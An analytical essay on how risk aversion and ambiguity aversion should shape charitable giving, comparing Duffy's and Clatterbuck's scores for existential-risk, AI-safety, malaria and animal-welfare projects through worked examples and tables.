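On a coin flip, option A leads to a world worth 10 or 20, and option B to one worth 10 or 20 + x. For any positive x, B stochastically dominates A because its worse outcome is the same and its better outcome is higher. Yet A adds 10 units whether the coin lands heads or tails, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. With the risk weighting r(p) = p², a donor who is risk-averse about the difference they make values B at 0.25 × (20 + x), and so picks A unless x is above 20. Even with the milder exponent of 1.54, x has to be above about 9 for the donor to pick B.

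The same attitude can defeat a group's shared aims. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives, and a risky project, which saves either four lives or none with equal chances. The risky projects are linked so that if both people choose them, exactly one succeeds. If x is 0.5 and r(p) = p², each person values the risky project at 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the safe one at 1.5. Both choose the safe project, and together they do 3 lives' worth of good, when choosing the risky projects would have saved 4 lives for certain.

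Talking would not help, because each would still prefer the safe project whatever the other did. Greaves and colleagues show that this cannot happen to risk-neutral people who share the same values and probabilities. Such people never have a reason to leave the best joint plan, although they may still fail to coordinate on it.

The collective argument is weaker than the dominance argument. Greaves and colleagues admit that two benevolent people can also defeat their shared aims if one is averse to bad states of the world and the other is risk-neutral. They suggest either that benevolence requires a particular attitude to risk or that the definition of defeat should exclude such disagreements. Rio and Renzo, by contrast, have the same attitude, and it still leads them to the worse result.

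They could avoid this problem by being cautious about the difference they make together. But then there is no clear reason to limit the group to two people. Once it includes everyone, this caution is hard to distinguish from ordinary concern for the world.

A single donor faces a similar choice between judging each donation separately and judging a lifetime of donations together. With r(p) = p², a 10% chance of adding 150 units is worth 1.5, so the donor would rather add 10 for certain. But a hundred independent gambles like this, judged together, are worth about 1,250, while a hundred sure gains are worth 1,000, so whether the donor should gamble depends on how they judge their donations. Duffy's model covers only a single donation, so it can't be used to settle this. Judging a lifetime of giving together would help projects with a modest chance of success, such as road-safety campaigns,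 but not ones with a one-in-a-million chance, because a lifetime includes too few donations for the successes and failures to average out.

### Clatterbuck's two defenses

In 2024 Clatterbuck explored two ways to defend this attitude. One treats it as a practical strategy for improving the world. Donors can roughly estimate what a bed net adds, but they have no idea how much value the world contains in total. They might do better by focusing on what they can estimate, much as people may do more good by looking after their own families than by dividing their care equally among everyone.

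But the right amount of caution depends on the total, and looking only at the change leaves that out. Someone who has $950 and needs $1,000 by tomorrow should look for a safe way to make $50, while someone who has only $100 may need a long shot. Clatterbuck concludes that the strategy probably does not work in every case, and perhaps not very often.

She offers a partial safeguard against choosing dominated options. In the coin example, B succeeds exactly when the world would otherwise be worse. If the state of the world were independent of the donor's success, and the safe option had the better worst case, the risky option could not dominate it. But with the long-tailed uncertainty in Tarsney's argument, there may be no worst case, and the risky option could still dominate.

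Independence also fails for catastrophe prevention, which makes a difference only when disaster would otherwise have struck. This failure does not always produce dominance. Of the two example projects, X is more likely to avoid the disaster, but only Y can leave the world 10 units better than it would have been without the disaster, so neither dominates.

Clatterbuck's other defense is that making a difference has value in itself. Greaves and colleagues suspect that people with this attitude really want more meaningful lives, which is different from wanting a better world. Clatterbuck replies that we also object to Jane's gamble, even though Jane's life is not ours. A community that spent all its resources on animals that turned out not to be sentient would have wasted something important. This argument makes the attitude look less self-centered, but it also favors judging a community's efforts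 together, which would leave individual donors freer to take risks.

She also appeals to moral luck. People blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely, even if both took the same risk. Perhaps they are also right to give more credit to an action that did good than to one that only might have. Many utilitarians would reject both judgments.

Finally, Clatterbuck suggests that improvement may matter for its own sake. Many people think a life that goes from misery to happiness is better than one that goes the other way, even if the total happiness is the same. But improvement over time is different from improvement compared with doing nothing. For example, a donor who prevents a catastrophe makes the world far better than it would have been, but it may be no better than it was the day before.

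### The pull toward doing nothing

Measuring every option against inaction creates a bias toward inaction. Suppose that acting and not acting each carry a 50% chance of causing a tornado through some unpredictable chain of events, but in opposite circumstances. The world's prospects are the same either way. Yet compared with inaction, the action has an even chance of making things 1 unit better or 1 unit worse, so with r(p) = p² it is worth −0.5. Almost any action has side effects like this. Duffy counts only direct effects, so even the positive scores for hens and bed nets might not stay positive if indirect effects were included. Bed nets may increase meat consumption by saving lives, and changes in farming may affect huge numbers of wild animals.

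The bias also discourages donors from stopping other people's gambles. Suppose a foundation plans to fund a project with equal chances of adding or destroying 100 units. A cautious donor would never fund it, because it is worth −50 when r(p) = p². Now suppose the donor could persuade the foundation to choose something that adds 10 units for certain. Compared with leaving the plan alone, persuasion gains 110 units if the gamble would have failed and loses 90 if it would have succeeded. It is worth −90 + 0.25 × 200 = −40, so the donor does not attempt it.

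One fix is to discount large gains and large losses equally, so that the tornado effects cancel. This would also reduce the influence of tiny chances of enormous benefit or harm, but the donor would still compare every option with doing nothing.

Another option is to match outcomes by rank before subtracting, comparing the worst result of acting with the worst result of doing nothing, and so on up to the best. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 20 + x. A now adds 10 at both ranks, while B adds 10 and 10 + x, so the donor correctly chooses B. However, these are no longer differences the donor would make in any actual situation. The ranking of actions also comes to depend on the rest of the world, which, through Tarsney's argument, could lead back to long-shot projects.

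A more radical fix drops inaction as the baseline and compares each option with every other. The ranking of two options can then depend on whether a third is available, which many decision theorists consider irrational. Some versions also favor long shots more strongly than expected value does. Suppose a donor can either save one person for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. Choosing the certain option carries a one-in-a-million risk of saving 999,999 fewer people than the long shot would have. A donor who puts enough weight on large losses will therefore choose the long shot.

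## Ambiguity aversion, and which existential-risk projects withstand it

A bet on a fair coin involves risk, but the odds are known. Funding a project to prevent an engineered pandemic also involves ambiguity, because nobody knows how much the project changes the odds, or even in which direction. In a classic illustration by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because preferring the first urn when red wins implies that the probability is below 50%, and preferring it when black wins implies that it is above 50%.

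In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Lara Buchak treats the two attitudes as independent, so a donor can have either without the other. For ambiguity, Buchak uses a rule called α-maximin. The donor works out an option's expected value under every set of probabilities they take seriously, then averages the lowest and highest results:

Value = (1 − α) × lowest expected value + α × highest expected value

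A donor with α below one half is ambiguity-averse, giving the worse case more weight than the better one. Suppose Project X is equally likely to cut the chance of a 1,000-unit disaster by 3 percentage points, a gain of 30, or to raise it by 1 point, a loss of 10. Its average value is 10, the same as Project Y's certain gain of 10. But if α is a quarter, X is worth 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 10 = 0. A weight above one half on the worse case makes Y the better choice, and a weight above three quarters makes X worse than doing nothing.

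A strict expected-value maximizer will say that if the two cases really are equally likely, the donor should act as if X cuts the risk by 1 point. Buchak replies that many philosophers think rationality does not require, and may even forbid, a single sharp probability. When three plausible climate models give different probabilities for a drastic rise in sea level, scientists generally report the range instead of the average. The reply is strongest when people call the cases "equally likely" only because they don't know which is more likely.

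### Steady programs, insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak compares three ways to add 1 unit of expected value. A steady program adds about 1 unit in almost every outcome. "Existential insurance", such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, cuts the chance of losing 100 units by one percentage point. An "existential lottery ticket", such as a program to colonize Mars, raises the chance of gaining 100 units by one percentage point.

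A donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes ranks insurance first and the lottery ticket last, while an ambiguity-averse donor ranks the steady program first. If the one-point change could be anywhere from zero to two points, the insurance and the lottery ticket are each worth between 0 and 2 units, and with α at a quarter they are each worth 0.5. If a donor has both attitudes, the stronger one determines whether insurance or the steady program ranks higher. When all three have equal expected value, only ambiguity aversion can put the steady program ahead of both others, so a donor who prefers bed nets for their reliability may be averse to ambiguity and not to risk. However, Buchak's insurance can fail but never backfire, so its value never falls below zero.

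Ambiguity about whether existential-risk work helps counts against it, but ambiguity about how dangerous the world is can favor it. Suppose nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 15%, but X is sure to cut that chance by a tenth either way. With three quarters of the weight on the worse case, doing nothing is worth 0.75 × (−150) + 0.25 × (−50) = −125, and X raises this to −112.5. X is now worth 12.5, more than Y's 10.

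Ambiguity can also be a reason to split donations, but only if the unknown probabilities are linked. Suppose two charities rely on rival theories of a disease. Each $100 adds 2 units if the charity's theory is right and 1 unit if it is wrong. One theory has a 25% chance of being right and the other 75%, but nobody knows which is which. Giving $200 to one charity has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5 units, or 2.75 with α at a quarter. Splitting the money has an expected value of exactly 3. If both theories could have a 25% chance at once, splitting would not remove the worst case, so a cautious donor would gain nothing by it.

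### Duffy's expected difference made

Duffy's model for this attitude is expected difference made (EDM). It gives a project credit for lowering the probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe would have happened without the project. Since nobody knows how much a project changes that probability, or in which direction, Duffy produces many estimates of the change and gives the worst ones extra weight. She applies the same weighting to REU, whose results vary widely with the assumed background risk and the project's effect on it. In her summary, she calls the two levels of aversion "lower" and "higher" but doesn't give the weights, so the scores are the best guide to their strength.

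| Option | Risk-neutral | EDM, lower aversion | EDM, higher aversion | REU, higher ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky existential-risk project | 5.0 | 3.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Long-term conservative existential-risk project | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Near-term risky existential-risk project | 3.2 | 1.7 | −3.1 | −2.2 |
| Near-term conservative existential-risk project | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
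| Cage-free hen campaigns | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Shrimp ammonia (hypothetical) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Shrimp stunning | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Road-safety laws | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.89 | Not given |

Ambiguity aversion affects some existential-risk projects much more than others. At the lower level of aversion, the long-term risky project loses about 95% of its value, and at the higher level it is far worse than doing nothing. The long-term conservative project loses little value, and at the higher level it is about forty times as good as hen campaigns. The near-term conservative project is about half as good as hen campaigns, as it is without any aversion.

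The conservative projects get these scores because Duffy counted lowering the probability of catastrophe as an achievement. When she gave credit only for catastrophes averted, both projects scored worse than doing nothing at moderate aversion. A donor who is cautious about making a difference therefore has to decide what counts as a difference before ranking the projects.

The unexplained fall in REU scores carries over to the last column, but the effect of adding ambiguity aversion is still visible. Adding it roughly halves the REU value of the conservative projects and of hen campaigns, cuts that of the ammonia project to about a sixth, and turns that of both risky projects negative. Any boost from wanting to avoid the worst outcomes is too small to keep a project's value positive if the project might well make those outcomes more likely.

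EDM seems to penalize likely failure whether or not the odds are known, and Duffy classes it as a difference-making model. For example, a campaign for new road safety laws will probably fail, but a donor who trusts the estimated odds faces no ambiguity. The campaign still loses about three-fifths of its value at the higher level. A donor who dislikes only unknown odds should penalize road safety less than Duffy's model does. In an online discussion, Clatterbuck distinguished at least three approaches to ambiguity, one of which reduces it to risk aversion about outcomes.

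According to *Better difference-making views*, some objections to difference-making risk aversion also apply to ambiguity aversion. The bias toward inaction seems to be one of them. EDM compares each project with doing nothing, so a side effect that could be good or bad would count against the project even if the side effects of inaction were just as unpredictable.

### Twelve ways to spend $100 million

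In her follow-up for Rethink Priorities, Duffy counted only benefits to people living in the next 120 to 180 years. The shorter period covers the lives of her possible grandchildren, and the longer extends to her great-great-grandchildren. She assumed that the population and quality of life would stay near today's levels or rise slightly.

Duffy built twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. They differ in the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of a backfire and the reduction in risk if the project succeeds. She expressed the reduction in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per $1 billion.

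| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Reduction if good | Average reduction | DALYs per $1,000 | EDM score, higher aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 | 2.4 |
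| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 | −2.6 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 | −3.5 |

Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, but with higher ambiguity aversion, Scenario 7 scores 2.8 and Scenario 9 scores −2.6. In Scenarios 4, 6 and 7, the project has an 81% chance of lowering existential risk and a 9% chance of raising it. In Scenarios 1, 2 and 9, the chance of raising the risk is also 9%, but the chance of lowering it is only 11%, and the project has no effect the other 80% of the time.

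A low chance of backfire is therefore not enough to give a project a positive score. Scenarios 3, 5 and 8 raise the risk about 40% of the time and still have positive scores. A simplified calculation can show why, with a success worth 100 units, a backfire worth −30, and r(p) = p² standing in for Duffy's weights. A project that succeeds 11% of the time and backfires 9% of the time is worth −30 + 0.91² × 30 + 0.11² × 100, or about −4. One that succeeds 49.5% of the time and backfires 40.5% of the time is worth about +5. Successes confined to the top tenth of the possibilities get almost no weight, so they cannot offset even rare harm. In Duffy's scenarios, a backfire can also be as large as a success in the first kind of project, but at most 60% as large in the second.

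For a risk-neutral donor, an existential-risk project is at least ten times as good as bed nets if it reduces the risk by about 1.5 basis points or more per $1 billion. Bed nets avert 19.1 DALYs per $1,000. As a rough check, eight billion people living for 150 years make 1.2 trillion life-years, and 1.5 basis points of that is 180 million, or 180 life-years per $1,000, which is close to ten times the bed-net figure. According to Clatterbuck, existential-risk researchers typically estimate in surveys that an effective project reduces the risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion, so the 1.5-point threshold is well within the range of their estimates.

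A project can pass that threshold and still not withstand ambiguity aversion, as in scenario 9. The projects that do withstand it depend on more optimistic assumptions. Duffy graded the scenarios by how many assumptions favored existential-risk work. She called scenarios 1 and 2 "extremely plausible and conservative", and both turn negative. Scenarios 6 and 7, which hold up best among those she did not consider implausible, are only "possible yet not conservative". An ambiguity-averse donor needs a project that will very probably work, and Duffy's results do not establish that one is available.

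Duffy also makes assumptions that favor existential-risk work, including that every project is good in expectation and that no backfire is larger than the success it replaces. Other assumptions favor health and animal projects. She assumes that they have little chance of causing harm, and that $100 million spent on them is sure to have some effect if the animals are sentient.

### If hens and shrimp matter much less

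Duffy's original welfare ranges make it hard for any existential-risk project to beat animal work over this period. Hen campaigns avert 1,132 DALYs per $1,000 and the ammonia project averts 1,471. Only scenario 11, which Duffy considers implausible, is more than ten times as good as either.

She then assumed that hens, if sentient, have welfare ranges between 0.01 and 0.04 of a human's, and shrimp between 0.001 and 0.01, with the same probabilities of sentience as before. Hen campaigns fall to 73 DALYs per $1,000, still almost four times the figure for bed nets. The shrimp ammonia project falls to 18.5, about level with nets, and shrimp stunning to 0.5. The case for shrimp work is much more sensitive to the assumed welfare ranges than the case for hen campaigns.

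At the higher level of ambiguity aversion, scenario 7 ties with hen campaigns under the original ranges and is about sixteen times as good under the lower ones. Scenario 4 is about three times as good as hen campaigns under the lower ranges. For a donor who has found a dependable existential-risk project, the choice between it and hen work can depend almost entirely on how much a hen can suffer. Scenarios 1, 2 and 9 remain worse than doing nothing regardless of how much hens can suffer.

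### What this means for AI safety

Neither of Duffy's reports models an AI project. In the 2024 talk, Clatterbuck rated some AI projects but warned that the ratings were speculative. AI governance and evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, looked fairly safe for risk-averse donors. A pause in AI development looked somewhat riskier, because it might let malicious actors get ahead. Designing and deploying new agentic capabilities, which let AI systems act on their own, might have high expected value but looked poor under several kinds of risk aversion.

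Her examples come from biosecurity. It is hard to imagine protective equipment or air filtration causing an extinction-level pandemic, and both do some good even if none ever comes. Hunting for dangerous viruses could help scientists prepare vaccines, but people who want to cause harm could obtain the findings. Clatterbuck also argues that actions are less predictable when they change underlying causal structures or involve people who react to one another. By that test, it is doubtful that AI governance belongs in the safe group, since laws change how companies and governments behave. Evaluations may be easier to defend, provided their results do not create false confidence.

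Clatterbuck adds that an ambiguity-averse donor should favor research that resolves uncertainty. Whether this holds depends on the donor's alternatives. Suppose a study could reveal whether Project X would gain 30 units or lose 10. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the study is worth 5 units to a risk-neutral donor who weights the two outcomes equally, and 7.5 to a cautious donor who puts three quarters of the weight on the worse one. If the donor could instead fund Project Y for a certain gain of 10, the study is worth 10 to the risk-neutral donor but only 5 to the cautious one, who already has a safe choice.

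Rethink Priorities has since included AI grantmaking in the model behind its Cross-Cause Fund, but the estimates do not show which AI projects are safe bets. In its methodology, Rethink Priorities says that nobody knows how to divide extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear threats, and that small changes in the division can change where much of the money goes. Accordingly, it says on the fund's home page that it is less confident in the split among catastrophic-risk funds than in the other splits.

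Another concern in the methodology, described as most relevant to AI grantmakers, is that one bad policy intervention can damage related ones. An estimate for a single grant could leave out this kind of backfire. The model lowers a fund's estimated overall effectiveness as the fund grows, but it doesn't separate a falling chance of success from a rising chance of harm. An ambiguity-averse donor would react very differently to the two.

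In replies to questions about the fund, Rethink Priorities staff said that a highly risk-averse donor who gives even 1% weight to effects more than 500 years away might avoid some catastrophic-risk funds, because those funds could permanently harm the future. They also explained that a 40% discount on non-AI work, meant to cover the ways AI might make that work less useful, was based on informal conversations and their own judgment. Raising the discount to 90% would not send much more money to AI work, partly because donors who reject projects with a low chance of success still reject them when the alternatives get worse.

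The newer model also lets a donor respond to ambiguity by leaving out a long-run effect if the best guess about whether it is good or bad seems arbitrary. EDM would instead give extra weight to the possibility that the effect is bad. An AI policy project with useful near-term effects and unknowable long-run ones could therefore have a modest positive value under the first approach and an enormous negative value under EDM.

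### Malde's unanswered question

Jack Malde, who writes the blog The Ethical Economist, argued that the CURVE sequence criticized existential-risk reduction in general without showing whether particular projects remain robustly good. Malde asked whether any project has lasting effects that would not have happened anyway. A project that prevents one disaster achieves much less if another soon follows, or if someone else was about to do the same work.

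Duffy's conservative projects are a partial answer, since they show that existential-risk work can stay valuable under strong ambiguity aversion if it will probably succeed and seldom backfires. But they are profiles, not organizations a donor can fund, and Duffy assumed that their effects would last, which is what Malde was asking about. Malde cites Arvo Muñoz Morán's report in the same sequence, which suggests that a project's effect on risk is unlikely to last more than 50 years. Duffy counts 100 to 1,000 years of benefits even for near-term projects, so a 50-year limit would reduce their value several times over. Malde, who prefers risk-neutral expected value, would probably find this a more serious problem than any of the ambiguity-averse scores.

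Malde suggests looking for events that lock in the future. If the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) gained lasting power over everyone else, helping a democracy build it before a totalitarian state did could have permanent benefits. But lasting effects magnify the pessimistic estimates of a project's value as well as the optimistic ones. Speeding up one country's work could provoke its rival or leave less time for safety work. An ambiguity-averse donor who took those possibilities seriously would consider this work closer to Duffy's long-term risky project than to her conservative one.
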